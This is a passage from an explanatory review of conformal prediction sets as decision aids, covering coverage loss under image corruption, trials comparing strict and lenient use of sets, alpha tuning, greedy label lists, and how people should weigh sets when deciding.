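When blur or snow makes the model unsure, it spreads its probability over more labels, so RAPS has to include more of them to reach its threshold of total probability. But RAPS doesn't guarantee that the set will grow enough. If a change in the images made the model confident in a wrong label, RAPS would reach the threshold after only a few labels, and the set would be short and omit the correct one.

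Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, give examples of this failure with a different conformal score. They calibrated sets for 80% coverage on clean images, then altered the appearance of the test images and added noise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, coverage fell from 72% under mild changes to 24% under severe ones. The average set also shrank, from 0.73 labels to 0.41 (the averages are below one because many sets were empty). On CIFAR-100, coverage fell from 75% to 56%, while the average set grew only from 4.5 labels to 5.0. Recalibrating with labelled images from the most severe condition brought coverage back to 80%, but the sets then averaged 17 labels. A person looking at the original sets would have had almost no sign that the model had become less reliable.

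Results on ImageNet vary with the method and the model. *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022) tested APS, the older method that RAPS modifies, and found that sets with a 90% target on photographs had only 64% coverage on sketches of the same kinds of object. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) used newer models, and APS kept its coverage at or near the target on several altered versions of ImageNet by producing much larger sets. RAPS lost more coverage in those tests because its penalty on long sets limited how much they could grow. Display designers therefore face a trade-off, because the penalty that keeps sets readable also makes them less reliable when conditions change. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023)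 found that even minor corruption often pushes coverage below a 90% target, although RAPS with the stronger networks usually stayed within a few points of it under moderate corruption.

The sets in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues also fell short of their target coverage on corrupted images. Over all 25,000 images with each kind of corruption, RAPS coverage ranged from 91% with defocus blur to 72% with glass blur, and averaged about 80% against a target of 95%. But participants saw a selection of corrupted images for which 95% of the sets contained the right label. The selection did not raise the coverage of the top-10 lists, which was about 70% both in the full collection and in the experiment. Coverage was therefore 25 percentage points higher for sets than for top-10 lists in the experiment, but would have been only about 10 points higher in a random sample of corrupted images. People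 shown such a sample would probably have gained less from sets on the hard images, and perhaps nothing.

Jessica Hullman acknowledges that the team would ideally have tested some cases where the stated guarantee was false. They would have had to cherry-pick images to damage the sets' coverage as badly as that of the single answers. Hullman thinks the results are most relevant when someone has reason to expect coverage to decline gently, but doubts that people would often know this in advance. Even so, Hullman thinks a set with a misleading guarantee might be better than expressing no uncertainty if it leads people to consider more possibilities.

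The corruption also made the task harder for people, whose accuracy without help fell from 53% to 38%. Other changes might affect only the model. For example, an attacker can make a model confident in a wrong label by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. The sets would then be less useful compared with people's own judgement, so Zhang and colleagues propose testing both deliberate attacks and changes that don't affect human accuracy.

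### How near the wrong answers came

A wrong label can still be useful if it is close to the right one, so the team counted the steps through the category tree from each answer to the correct label. On hard corrupted images whose sets were smaller, people's answers averaged 4.2 steps away with sets, 4.8 with top-10 lists, 5.7 without help and 6.2 with a single suggested label.

These averages count right answers as zero steps, so a group can lower its average just by being right more often. Dividing each average by the group's share of wrong answers gives a rough distance for the wrong answers alone, which is between 7.4 and 7.7 steps for all four groups. On these images, sets led to more right answers, but the wrong answers were no closer to the truth than the other groups' wrong answers.

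Zhang and colleagues also suggest that larger sets may guide people closer to the truth, since people with sets were on average 3.4 steps away on the images with larger sets and 4.2 on those with smaller ones. But the images themselves probably account for most of the difference, because people without help came about as close as people with sets on the images with larger sets and were much further away on the others.

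The measure is more informative on hard uncorrupted images with smaller sets. People shown a single answer were about as accurate as people without help, but their answers were closer to the truth, at 1.8 steps away compared with 2.4. Apparently, when the model is working normally, even a wrong suggestion can point people to the right kind of object. People shown sets were closer still, at 1.5 steps, though they also gave more right answers.

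### When to show nothing

Zhang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to withhold predictions for hard corrupted images that need large sets, because people shown the longest sets were only as accurate as people without help. Withholding the sets would save people the time of looking through 91 labels, but it wouldn't improve accuracy. The case for withholding is stronger with the other displays. On the same images, hiding the top-10 lists would have raised accuracy from about 30% to 52%, and hiding the single answers would have raised it from about 41% to 52%.

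These cases are hard to recognise without knowing the right answer. Set size is visible, so long sets could be hidden, but the cut-off would have to be chosen carefully. Sets helped people a great deal on easy corrupted images with larger sets, which averaged 28 labels, and on hard ones with smaller sets, which averaged 30. Hiding every set with more than 20 labels would lose those gains. A cut-off nearer 60 might mainly affect the images where sets were useless, but that number is based on the averages of a few small groups.

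Zhang and colleagues propose training a model to detect such cases. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) develop a similar method in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*. They take a small number of labelled cases from the new setting and use some to train an "audit" model, which predicts whether the old model's top answer is right. For example, if the old model classifies a payment as fraud and the audit model estimates a 60% chance that this is correct, the revised probabilities are 60% for fraud and 40% for no fraud. They then use the remaining labelled cases to calibrate sets based on the revised probabilities. Overall coverage holds because the calibration cases come from the new setting, and the sets tend to be longer where the old model is likely to be wrong.

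An audit model of this kind could be used to warn people that the top answer is doubtful, but it wouldn't be enough to decide when to withhold a set. A good one would flag both groups of hard corrupted images, since the top answer was wrong for nearly all of them. Hiding the sets would not have lowered accuracy in one group, but would have lowered it by about 21 percentage points in the other. The groups differed in how well people could do on their own, which has to be learned from people's own answers. The deferral scheme by Babbar and colleagues uses such data, but they tested it only on small, ordinary images.

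## Do people do better when they must choose from the set?

In the trials by Babbar, Cresswell, Zhang and their colleagues, participants could always pick a label outside the prediction set. This is lenient use. Under strict use, a person must choose a label from the set, so a doctor who sees "eczema, psoriasis" can't enter ringworm, even if ringworm seems obvious.

People who are free to answer outside the set can also choose from it. Requiring them to choose from it therefore helps only if they would otherwise lose more right answers by leaving sets that contain them than they would gain by leaving sets that don't.

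### The argument for taking options away

Straitouri and colleagues argued for strict use in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*. Under lenient use, accuracy depends on how well people judge when to look outside the set, and research on confidence scores and explanations has not found a reliable way to help them do this. Strict use removes the need for that judgment. Alpha fixes how often the system forces a wrong answer, and designers can try different values and keep the one at which people are most accurate.

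The earlier formula, accuracy = c × s + (1 − c) × r, gives the price. Here c is coverage, and s and r are people's success rates when the set contains the right answer and when it doesn't. Strict use makes r zero, so it pays only if

c × (rise in s) > (1 − c) × r

With 95% coverage and an r of 0.2, strict use loses one correct answer in every 100 cases, and s must rise by just over one percentage point to offset this. With 80% coverage and the same r, s must rise by five points. Strict use is therefore more likely to help when sets rarely omit the right answer, or when people rarely notice that it is missing. On the three pictures with misleading sets in the deferral experiment by Babbar and colleagues, r was at most 0.07, so a strict rule would have lost very few correct answers.

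With 1,500 calibration cases, the threshold can take only 1,500 values, so alpha can be chosen by comparing 1,500 versions of the system. Straitouri and colleagues score each version with the model of a person described earlier, in which removing options leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged. They keep the version with the highest average predicted accuracy on a separate batch of cases. If the classifier is poor, the search can select a very low alpha, which leaves nearly every label on the list and is almost the same as giving no help.

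Straitouri and colleagues tested this on simulated people. One simulation used CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small photographs in ten categories and about 50 human answers per photograph. The researchers used those answers to work out which categories people confuse, then simulated the choices such people would make from each set. The original human answers were right 94.7% of the time, and the three classifiers were right 92.8% to 96.4% of the time. When the simulated people had to choose from a conformal set, they were right 98.7% to 99.0% of the time, compared with 96.7% to 98.0% for the best fixed-length lists.

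On artificial data, a simulated expert who was 90% accurate alone stayed at 90% even when the classifier was only 30% accurate. When the expert and the classifier were each 50% accurate, they reached 68% together. More accurate experts did best with a lower alpha and therefore larger sets, which suggests that a specialist should see larger sets than a trainee.

The CIFAR-10H figures are probably too optimistic, because in the main simulations a person's mistakes depend on the true label but not on the particular picture. In practice, people and classifiers often struggle with the same blurred photograph, so when the set is long, the person's choice is often harder than the simulations assume.

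Tuning alpha also weakens the connection with conformal prediction. The standard guarantee requires alpha to be independent of the calibration data, and tuning breaks that independence, so Straitouri and colleagues use a version that holds with high probability for one given calibration set. Their guarantee about the person's accuracy doesn't use coverage and would apply to any family of lists. It is also loose. With 1,500 cases and 95% confidence, it ensures only that accuracy with the chosen alpha is within about 12 percentage points of accuracy with the best one, although the gap was much smaller in simulations.

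### Strict and lenient use in a large trial

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) reported the first test with real people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They recruited 2,751 people through Prolific and collected 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a chair or a bear, under enough visual noise to make it hard to recognise. People on their own were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier, an older image model called VGG-19.

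The conformal score in this trial always adds labels in the order of the classifier's ranking, so each photograph has only 16 possible non-empty sets: the top label, the top two, and so on up to all 16. The team collected about ten answers for each of the 19,200 pairs of photograph and set. They could then work out the accuracy at any alpha by looking up which set that alpha would have produced for each photograph and how people had answered when they saw it.

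The strict version offered only the labels in the set. The lenient version added an option called "Other", which let people pick one of the remaining labels. The strict version gave higher accuracy at every alpha where either version did well. At high alphas, accuracy in both versions approaches unaided accuracy, because many sets are empty and people could choose from all 16 labels when they were.

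Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez plot the best strict accuracy on a graph but don't give the number. De Toni and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, cite the trial as evidence that strict sets can achieve complementarity, which would put the best accuracy above 84.8%. In their simulation with the same noisy photographs, a simulated person with well-tuned conformal sets was right 91.9% of the time. They also checked this kind of simulation against the trial's answers and found that it tends to overestimate real accuracy, so the real best accuracy was probably between 85% and 92%.

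The strict version succeeds partly because it automates some decisions. When a strict set has only one label, the person must accept the classifier's top answer. The classifier was nearly nine percentage points more accurate than people on this task, so letting it decide the easy photographs was bound to help. Straitouri and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that the best strict system can, in some settings, show either one label or all of them. This divides the cases between the model and the person, much like the deferral scheme by Babbar and colleagues.

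Strict use could do more harm where people know more than the model, because they would probably find more of the correct answers that the set misses. On the ObjectNet task in the Cresswell trial, for example, unaided people beat the classifier. Nobody appears to have compared strict and lenient use on such a task.

### Why the lenient group did worse

To explain the result, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted people's answers under lenient use. Wrong answers when the set contained the right label consistently outnumbered correct answers when the set lacked it.

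This count is suggestive but not conclusive. Someone with a good set can fail by choosing "Other" or by choosing a wrong label from the set, and strict use prevents only the first kind of failure. Suppose 1,000 cases include 20 rescues and 100 failures with good sets. If 60 of the people who failed had left the set, and half of them would have found the right label had they stayed, strict use would gain 30 correct answers and lose 20. If only 20 had left the set, strict use would gain 10 at the same rate and still lose 20. Strict use can improve accuracy only if failures outnumber rescues, but that alone doesn't show that it does. A direct comparison of accuracy is stronger evidence.

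The trial also can't show whether people could learn to make better use of the freedom to choose outside the set. If they saw the right answer after each case, as participants in the Cresswell trial did, they might learn which kinds of picture the classifier gets wrong. The strict rule protects against poor judgement about the classifier, so its advantage should shrink as that judgement improves.

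### Finding the best alpha with real people

The tuning method from the earlier paper needs a model of how people choose. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez replaced that method with a search that learns from people's real answers. The simplest search would try every alpha on many people and compare the results. But with 120 calibration photographs there are 120 alphas to try, and people would be using bad ones for much of the search.

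They save effort in their search by assuming counterfactual monotonicity, which means that a person who finds the right answer in a larger set would also have found it in a smaller set that still contains it.

Suppose the search has only seven alphas to choose from, and the next photograph shows a bear, which the classifier labels as probably a dog. The search begins with the middle alpha, 0.20, and the person sees "dog, bear, cat". The table shows what the search records for every alpha after the person's one answer.

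| Alpha | Set for this photograph | If the person picks "bear" | If the person picks "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | dog, bear, cat, elephant, bird, car | no result | wrong (inferred) |
| 0.10 | dog, bear, cat, elephant, bird | no result | wrong (inferred) |
| 0.15 | dog, bear, cat, elephant | no result | wrong (inferred) |
| 0.20 | dog, bear, cat | right (observed) | wrong (observed) |
| 0.25 | dog, bear | right (inferred) | no result |
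| 0.30 | dog | wrong (bear missing) | wrong (bear missing) |
| 0.35 | dog | wrong (bear missing) | wrong (bear missing) |

If the person picks "bear", the search has a result for four of the seven alphas. It then tries 0.10, the middle of the remaining three, with a new photograph and a new person. Once every alpha has at least one result, the search compares their success rates and drops any alpha whose plausible range for that rate lies entirely below another's. It then repeats the process with the rest.

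With 120 alphas, one pass takes about seven answers instead of 120, because each answer settles at least half of the remaining alphas. The mathematical result is about regret, the number of correct answers lost by not using the best alpha from the start. With m alphas and a planned length of T answers, expected regret after t answers is of order √(t × m × log T) for an ordinary search and √(t × log m × log T) for the new one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez replayed the answers from their trial through several searches, and the ones that used the assumption lost the fewest correct answers. The alphas they found also gave clearly higher accuracy than the alpha chosen with the simulated person, which is a good reason to tune on real answers where possible. However, the search needs the true label after every answer, and in medicine that can take months to arrive or never arrive.

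### What they could test about the assumption

The entries marked "bear missing" need no assumption, because under strict use nobody can pick a label that isn't in the set. No experiment can check the inferred entries, which do depend on the assumption, because a person who has already answered a question with three options can't answer it afresh with two.

A weaker version of the assumption, called interventional monotonicity, is testable. It assumes that people are, on average, right more often with a smaller set than with a larger one, as long as both contain the right label. The assumption about individuals implies this one, but this one could hold even if some individuals were exceptions.

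The trial suits this test because different people saw small and large sets for the same photograph, a comparison the Zhang trial lacked. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had too few answers to judge each photograph separately, so they sorted the photographs into five levels of difficulty. On the three hardest levels, both the better and the worse half of the participants were more accurate with smaller sets. On the easier photographs, people were nearly always right whatever the size of the set.

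The photographs with small sets in this comparison may have been easier for people, and sorting by difficulty only partly corrects for this. A two-label set contains the right label only if the classifier ranked it first or second, while a ten-label set can also contain a right label that the classifier ranked ninth. The small sets here therefore come from photographs that the classifier handled well.

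The search doesn't seem to depend heavily on the assumption. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez broke the pattern by shuffling right and wrong answers among the sets that contained the true label. Even when they did this for every photograph, one version of the search found an alpha that gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best available.

### Leaving out the answers a person would confuse

Even the best alpha may not give the best sets, because a conformal set takes labels from the top of the model's ranking downwards and can't skip one that the person finds confusing. De Toni and colleagues proved this with the three-label example described earlier. They also proved that finding the best possible set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every problem with many labels. Even finding a set that is reliably close to the best is hard in the worst case. A computer can try all 65,535 possible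 sets for 16 labels, but not for hundreds.

Their practical alternative is a greedy algorithm. It starts with the most probable label, then repeatedly adds whichever label gives the person the highest predicted accuracy, until it has used every label. It repeats this process using only the model's top label, then only the top two, and so on, and keeps the list with the highest predicted accuracy from all the runs. This ensures that the result is never predicted to be worse than a conformal set built from the same ranking.

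Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of eczema, a 30% chance of psoriasis and a 20% chance of ringworm. The doctor always recognises ringworm but can only guess between eczema and psoriasis. The possible conformal sets are:

- eczema alone, which gives 50% accuracy
- eczema and psoriasis, which gives 40%
- all three, which gives 60%

The greedy algorithm starts with eczema and then adds ringworm, because the doctor never confuses the two. That list gives 70% accuracy. Adding psoriasis would lower accuracy to 60%, so the algorithm leaves it out.

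The result is better on average, but every patient with psoriasis who looks like this one now gets a wrong diagnosis, because psoriasis is not on the list. The list contains the correct diagnosis only 70% of the time, compared with 100% for the full set, and the algorithm does not guarantee any level of coverage.

The greedy algorithm can also miss the best list. It always starts with the label the model rates most probable, because the predicted accuracy of a one-label list equals that label's probability. In the three-label example, the best list leaves out the most probable label, so the greedy algorithm can't reach it and does no better than the best conformal set.

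De Toni and colleagues found that such failures were rare in their simulations, where the greedy lists did as well as an exhaustive search. The table shows their results for the 16-category photographs, with a simulated person and the alpha that worked best for the conformal sets.

| Noise level | Person alone | Classifier alone | Best simple conformal set | Greedy list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
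| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

On these photographs, the greedy lists added between 0 and 1.4 percentage points, and results varied by nearly a point from run to run. The gains were larger on artificial data with weak experts. In one test with ten labels, the expert alone was right 38% of the time and the classifier about 70%. The expert was right 73% of the time when choosing from the best conformal method's sets, and 78% when choosing from the greedy lists. The greedy lists were longer on average than the conformal sets, but they were two to three times less likely to show the true label together with the label the expert most often mistook for it. This fits the idea that which wrong answers are on a list can matter more than how many there are.

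The simulated people in these tests chose exactly as the algorithm assumed they would. No real person used the greedy lists. To use them, a hospital would first need a record of enough of each doctor's past mistakes to know what that doctor confuses. An advantage of half a percentage point could easily disappear if that record was slightly wrong.

### A wildfire game

The same principle can apply to a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) asked 1,600 people to play ten rounds each of a game in which they try to save as much of a 100-tile forest as possible from a fire. Each turn, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the remaining fires may spread to neighboring healthy tiles, more easily where there are more trees.

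An AI agent, trained on 150,000 simulated games, gives each burning tile a score. The system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and lets the player choose only tiles scoring within a margin, epsilon, of the best. It also adds a little random noise, which helps in the search for a good epsilon. When epsilon is 0, the player has almost no choice but to follow the agent, and when it is 1, the player can choose any burning tile.

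These action sets are not conformal sets, because the team used no calibration cases to set the margin and nothing guarantees that the set contains the best move at any particular rate. The game is evidence about restricting people's choices, not about the value of the conformal guarantee.

With the best epsilon, players with narrowed choices earned an average reward 29.65% higher than people playing freely and 2.31% higher than the agent playing alone. The reward is a negative count of the tiles that catch fire, with slightly less weight on later losses, so these percentages are roughly the reductions in tiles lost. If unaided players lost 50 tiles, the agent would lose about 36 and players with narrowed choices about 35. Nearly all of the improvement over unaided play therefore came from the agent, and the players' own choices saved about one more tile.

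The result in the last tile is still interesting because beating a much stronger partner is the hard part of complementarity. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the team chose the best of several dozen epsilon values using the same games in which they measured the gain, which tends to overstate it. Several neighbouring values also beat the agent, so the result is less likely to be pure luck. Testing the chosen epsilon with new players would give a more reliable estimate.

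No group in the game saw the suggested tiles and was also free to choose others. The experiment therefore shows that narrowing the options helped, but not whether players would have done as well if the suggestions had been optional. Of these experiments, only the photograph trial directly compares requiring people to choose from the set with letting them choose outside it.

### Lost agency, rare cases and responsibility

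The most direct objection to strict use is that it sometimes stops people from giving an answer they know to be right. Its advocates accept this, and *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) proposes that the designer set a cap in advance on how often it may happen. Straitouri and colleagues also argued in their first paper that people naturally narrow their options before deciding, so a system that does this for them lets them save their effort for the cases that need it. That is a good argument for showing a short list, but people would save the same effort under lenient use.

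Another way to limit people's freedom is to restrict which decisions they make, but not the options they can choose from. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) describes a system called CoMatch that assigns some patients to appointment slots in a fictional hospital and leaves the rest for a person to assign. Nobody has to pick from a list they believe is wrong, although they have no say in the assignments the algorithm makes.

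Rare cases are a harder problem. Under a strict rule, accuracy can't be higher than coverage unless the system makes exceptions, as the photograph trial did for empty sets. When conditions change and coverage falls, this limit falls for everyone. On the images with glass blur in the collection behind the Zhang trial, a strict rule would have made at least 28% of answers wrong, however good the person was. The limit could have been much lower with that trial's fixed top-10 lists. On one group of hard images, a strict rule would have allowed at most 20% accuracy, compared with the 52% people achieved without help.

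The analyses of strict use discussed here all assume that new cases resemble the old ones. For extreme circumstances, Straitouri and colleagues compare people who must choose from the set to pilots, who work every day with systems that limit their actions but should still be able to switch them off. The comparison is only partly convincing, because automatic limits in a cockpit block actions that engineers expect to be dangerous, while a prediction set with 90% coverage routinely blocks the correct answer in one case out of ten.

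An off switch also brings back the problem that strict use was meant to solve, because someone has to judge when to distrust the model. If people can use the switch on any case, they can still choose outside the set, as in a lenient system, but with an extra step. If the switch applies to a whole clinic or a whole day, perhaps after a change of camera, someone has to notice that the model has become unreliable in general. That may be easier than spotting a single bad set, particularly if the clinic regularly checks coverage on cases with known answers.

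Researchers have paid less attention to who is responsible when the set forces an error. Suppose a doctor recognises melanoma but must choose between two harmless conditions because they are the only ones in the set. The record will show that the doctor made the diagnosis, although the designers' choice of alpha made the error unavoidable. If the set has only one label, the doctor signs for a decision that the model made alone. Straitouri and colleagues leave the ethical impact of their system to future work, and neither their later trial nor the wildfire study addresses who should answer for a forced mistake. A clinic could at least let doctors record their disagreement without changing the answer. This would keep the strict rule, show where the responsibility lies, and provide the evidence needed to tell whether doctors' objections are usually right.

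## Do people rely on sets too much, or misread them?

The case for strict use rests on the claim that people are poor judges of when to choose an answer outside the set. One form of poor judgement is over-reliance, which means following the model's output when one's own judgement or another source would have served better. A doctor who chooses from a set that lacks the right diagnosis isn't necessarily over-relying on it, because the choice was still sensible if nothing the doctor knew pointed to the missing diagnosis. Measuring over-reliance therefore requires a standard for how a person should use a set, but Hullman and colleagues argue that no single standard exists.

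### Why a set does not settle what to do

Calibrated probabilities provide a standard for making decisions. If a model is calibrated, 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance of melanoma are melanoma. For each possible action, a doctor with a calibrated probability for every diagnosis can multiply each probability by the harm the action would do if that diagnosis were correct, and add up the results. The doctor can then choose the action with the lowest total. If the doctor has no information beyond what the model uses and wants the best results on average, no other way of using the probabilities does better. But these probabilities are hard to get, because the amount of data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of possible answers.

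A prediction set is easier to produce, but its membership alone gives no indication of which answers are more likely. Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible answers, A, B and C, which have chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 before anyone sees a set. The model then gives the set {B, C}, with 95% coverage. They describe several ways a person might respond, including these:

- **Rescaling:** The person gives 95% to the set as a whole and divides it in proportion to the earlier chances. B was twice as likely as C, so B gets 0.633 and C gets 0.317. A gets the remaining 0.05.
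- **Equal chances:** The person forgets the 5% and treats the members as equally likely, so B and C get 0.5 each and A gets nothing.
- **Worst case:** The person uses no probabilities. For each action, they look at the worst result that any member of the set could bring, and they choose the action whose worst result is least bad.

These can lead to three different decisions. Suppose A, B and C are skin conditions, and the doctor can prescribe a cream, ask the patient to come back in two weeks or order a biopsy. The harms in the first three columns of numbers are invented, and the other columns are calculated from them.

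| Action | Harm if A | Harm if B | Harm if C | Expected harm (rescaling) | Expected harm (equal chances) | Worst harm within the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cream | 2 | 0 | 10 | 3.27 | 5.00 | 10 |
| Second visit | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.95 | 4.50 | 6 |
| Biopsy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5 |

A doctor who rescales prescribes the cream, one who assumes equal chances asks for a second visit, and one who plans for the worst case orders a biopsy. Neither the set nor its coverage shows that any of them is wrong.

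Hullman and colleagues classify rescaling as non-Bayesian, meaning that it doesn't follow the rules of probability for learning from evidence, although it looks the most careful because it uses all the numbers. Rescaling would make sense if the model sorted cases into groups that never overlap, with B and C always appearing together. Real sets overlap, and the particular combination of labels is informative.

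In a hypothetical group of 600 past patients, 300 had A, 200 had B and 100 had C. The model recognises B easily, so it gave the set {B} to 160 of the patients with B and {B, C} to the other 40. It also gave {B, C} to 80 patients with C and, by mistake, to 5 with A. Of the 125 patients given {B, C}, 64% had C, 32% had B and 4% had A. C was therefore twice as likely as B, although rescaling gives the opposite answer.

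Someone who knew this record could make the best use of the sets alone, but few people could learn it from experience. In the GoEmotions task, for example, ten possible emotions give 1,023 possible sets, and each participant judged only 50 comments. Someone who knew exactly how the features of a photograph relate to the diagnosis, on the other hand, would gain nothing from the set. The people a set can help are between these two cases. Hullman and colleagues note that whether simple rules such as rescaling beat ignoring the set depends on the setting.

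### The argument for planning for the worst

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that the worst-case rule is the best one for a certain kind of cautious person. In terms of the skin clinic, this person wants to set a limit on the harm to each patient so that the actual harm stays within the limit for at least 95% of patients. They also want the limits to be as low as possible on average. (The paper works with benefits instead of harms, and in finance this kind of goal is known as value at risk.)

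The proof applies only when the set is all the information the person has about the case. The person must know that coverage is at least 95% on average, but nothing else about how sets and answers are related, and must want the rule that does best in the worst case consistent with that coverage. The error rate must also be below 50%, which is no restriction in practice.

In the example, ordering the biopsy sets a limit of 5. If the doctor follows the rule for every patient, at least 95% should stay within their limits. The doctor can't tell which patients will be the exceptions, and the rule doesn't limit how badly things go for them.

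Kiyani and colleagues also prove that even a cautious person who knew the true probabilities could do no better than apply the worst-case rule to a well-designed set. But the set's design has to take account of how much harm each action would do. The RAPS sets in the trials depended only on the model's probabilities, so this result doesn't apply to them.

The worst-case rule also doesn't help in most of those trials, because an answer was either right or wrong. If a set contains two or more labels, any answer could be wrong, so every answer has the same worst case and the rule gives no reason to choose a label in the set over one outside it. The rule is useful when some actions have worse possible outcomes than others, as treatments do, but it can't show whether someone labelling photographs relied on a set too much.

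The worst-case rule's other weakness is that it ignores the 5% of cases in which the true diagnosis isn't in the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider a person who wants to keep the average harm low. Rare disasters can account for most of that average. Suppose A is a blood disorder that raises the harm from a biopsy from 5 to 100. The worst-case rule still recommends the biopsy, because A isn't in the set.

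For this person, Wang and Dobriban show that the quantity to minimise is

worst harm within the set + alpha × (worst harm outside the set − worst harm within it)

where the second part counts only if it is positive. The biopsy now scores 5 + 0.05 × 95 = 9.75. The second visit still scores 6, because nothing outside the set is worse than what is in it, so it becomes the better choice. With these numbers, any error rate above about 1% is enough to rule out the biopsy.

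Their derivation assumes that the set has at least 95% coverage for every kind of patient, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees that coverage only on average. They use the rule with ordinary coverage anyway, and argue from experiments that it still improves decisions. If coverage for patients like this one were 80%, the biopsy would score 24, so the formula can badly understate the danger.

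### When the person knows more than the model

Doctors usually have information the model lacks. They can ask about symptoms, feel a lump or notice that a patient seems worried. Even calibrated probabilities are less decisive as a result, because a model is calibrated only for the information it received.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% chance of melanoma, and 10 of them have it. The doctor refers anyone whose chance is above 20%, so a doctor who relied on the model alone would refer nobody and miss all 10 melanomas. But the doctor also asks whether the mole has changed recently. Twenty patients say yes, and eight of them have melanoma. The model's 10% is correct as an average over all 100 patients, but the chance is 40% for these 20 and 2.5% for the other 80.

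With rescaling, private knowledge about B and C properly affects how the 95% is divided between them, but evidence for A is almost useless. A is the only answer outside the set, so it gets exactly 5% however strong that evidence was. A doctor who was 99% sure of A before seeing the set {B, C} would be 5% sure afterwards.

In the record of 600 patients, the model gave the set {B, C} to 1 in 60 of the patients with A, 1 in 5 of those with B and 4 in 5 of those with C. If this doctor was initially 99% sure of A and divided the other 1% between B and C in the usual proportion, the set lowers the chance of A only to about 80%. This assumes that, among patients with the same condition, the doctor's evidence is unrelated to which set the model gives. The doctor should still choose A, which is outside the set, even though sets like it contain the right answer 96% of the time.

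Someone who assumes equal chances ignores private knowledge. A doctor following the worst-case rule can use it only to strike out a member she knows to be impossible. If she could rule out C, the cream would become the best choice, but if C were merely very unlikely, the rule would still recommend a biopsy. Evidence for A wouldn't affect the recommendation, and the proof by Kiyani and colleagues doesn't cover a doctor who has such evidence.

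Hullman and colleagues suggest combining the model's prediction with the person's own into a single probability that is calibrated for both. That would restore a clear standard, but it requires a record of the person's predictions as well as the model's. They also point out that until recently organisations had few ways to find out whether their experts had useful information that the model lacked. Without that knowledge, an outsider who sees a doctor reject a set can't tell whether the doctor was stubborn or well informed.

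### What adoption rates can show

The most common measure of reliance, the adoption rate, is much cruder. It is the share of cases in which a person's final answer comes from the displayed set or list. Cresswell and colleagues compared this rate with the coverage they stated on the screen.

| Task | Stated coverage | Adoption of conformal sets | Adoption of top-3 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 94% | 95% | 97% |
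| GoEmotions | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Few-NERD | 98% | 99% | 99% |

People chose an answer from conformal sets about as often as the stated coverage, and from top-3 lists slightly more often. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that people may be better able to tell when to trust conformal sets because the sets vary in length. They had not planned this analysis and report no significance tests for it.

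The differences are small. On Few-NERD, one percentage point is half an answer per person. On GoEmotions, the top-3 lists contained the right emotion 94.4% of the time, more than the screen stated, so the 94% adoption rate was no higher than their actual coverage. On ObjectNet, adoption exceeded actual coverage by about two points for top-3 lists and about one point for conformal sets. A top-3 list was also longer than the average conformal set, so even someone who ignored the suggestions would have picked a listed answer more often by chance.

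People can also behave very differently even when their adoption rates match the sets' coverage. The table below shows three imaginary people, each with an adoption rate of 92%, across 1,000 cases with 92% coverage.

| | Leaves exactly the bad sets | Leaves sets at random | Leaves only good sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in set, person chooses from it | 920 | 846 | 840 |
| Right answer in set, person leaves | 0 | 74 | 80 |
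| Right answer missing, person chooses from set | 0 | 74 | 80 |
| Right answer missing, person leaves | 80 | 6 | 0 |

A person who answers outside the set in exactly the 80 cases where it lacks the right answer has a chance to get all 80 right. Someone who does so in 80 cases at random gives up the right answer in 74 of them for a chance to get the other 6 right. To tell these people apart, researchers would have to report separately how often people choose from sets that contain the right answer and from sets that don't.

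An adoption rate above the coverage can be sensible when people can't tell which sets contain the right answer. On GoEmotions, people who saw conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time. Only 8% of the sets lacked the right answer, so someone who chose an answer outside a randomly selected set could be right at most about 8% of the time. People who can't tell good sets from bad ones should therefore choose from the set 100% of the time. If they rejected one set in twelve to match the 92% coverage, they would do worse.

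Participants had little chance to learn which sets to reject. They were shown the right answer after each response, but a typical participant would have seen only about six sets that left it out in the ObjectNet test, four in GoEmotions and one in Few-NERD.

The follow-up with a weaker image model is somewhat better evidence that people noticed bad sets. Adoption of the sets fell along with their coverage, to roughly 80%. People were good at this task unaided, so they probably recognised many objects that were missing from the sets. But adoption would also fall if people ignored the sets and named what they saw, because it measures how often their answers agree with the sets, whether or not the sets influenced them. A useful baseline would be how often people who aren't shown the set choose an answer that is in it.

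People who can't recognise the right answer themselves may follow a misleading set almost every time, as participants did with the three in Babbar and colleagues' deferral experiment.

### How people described using the lists

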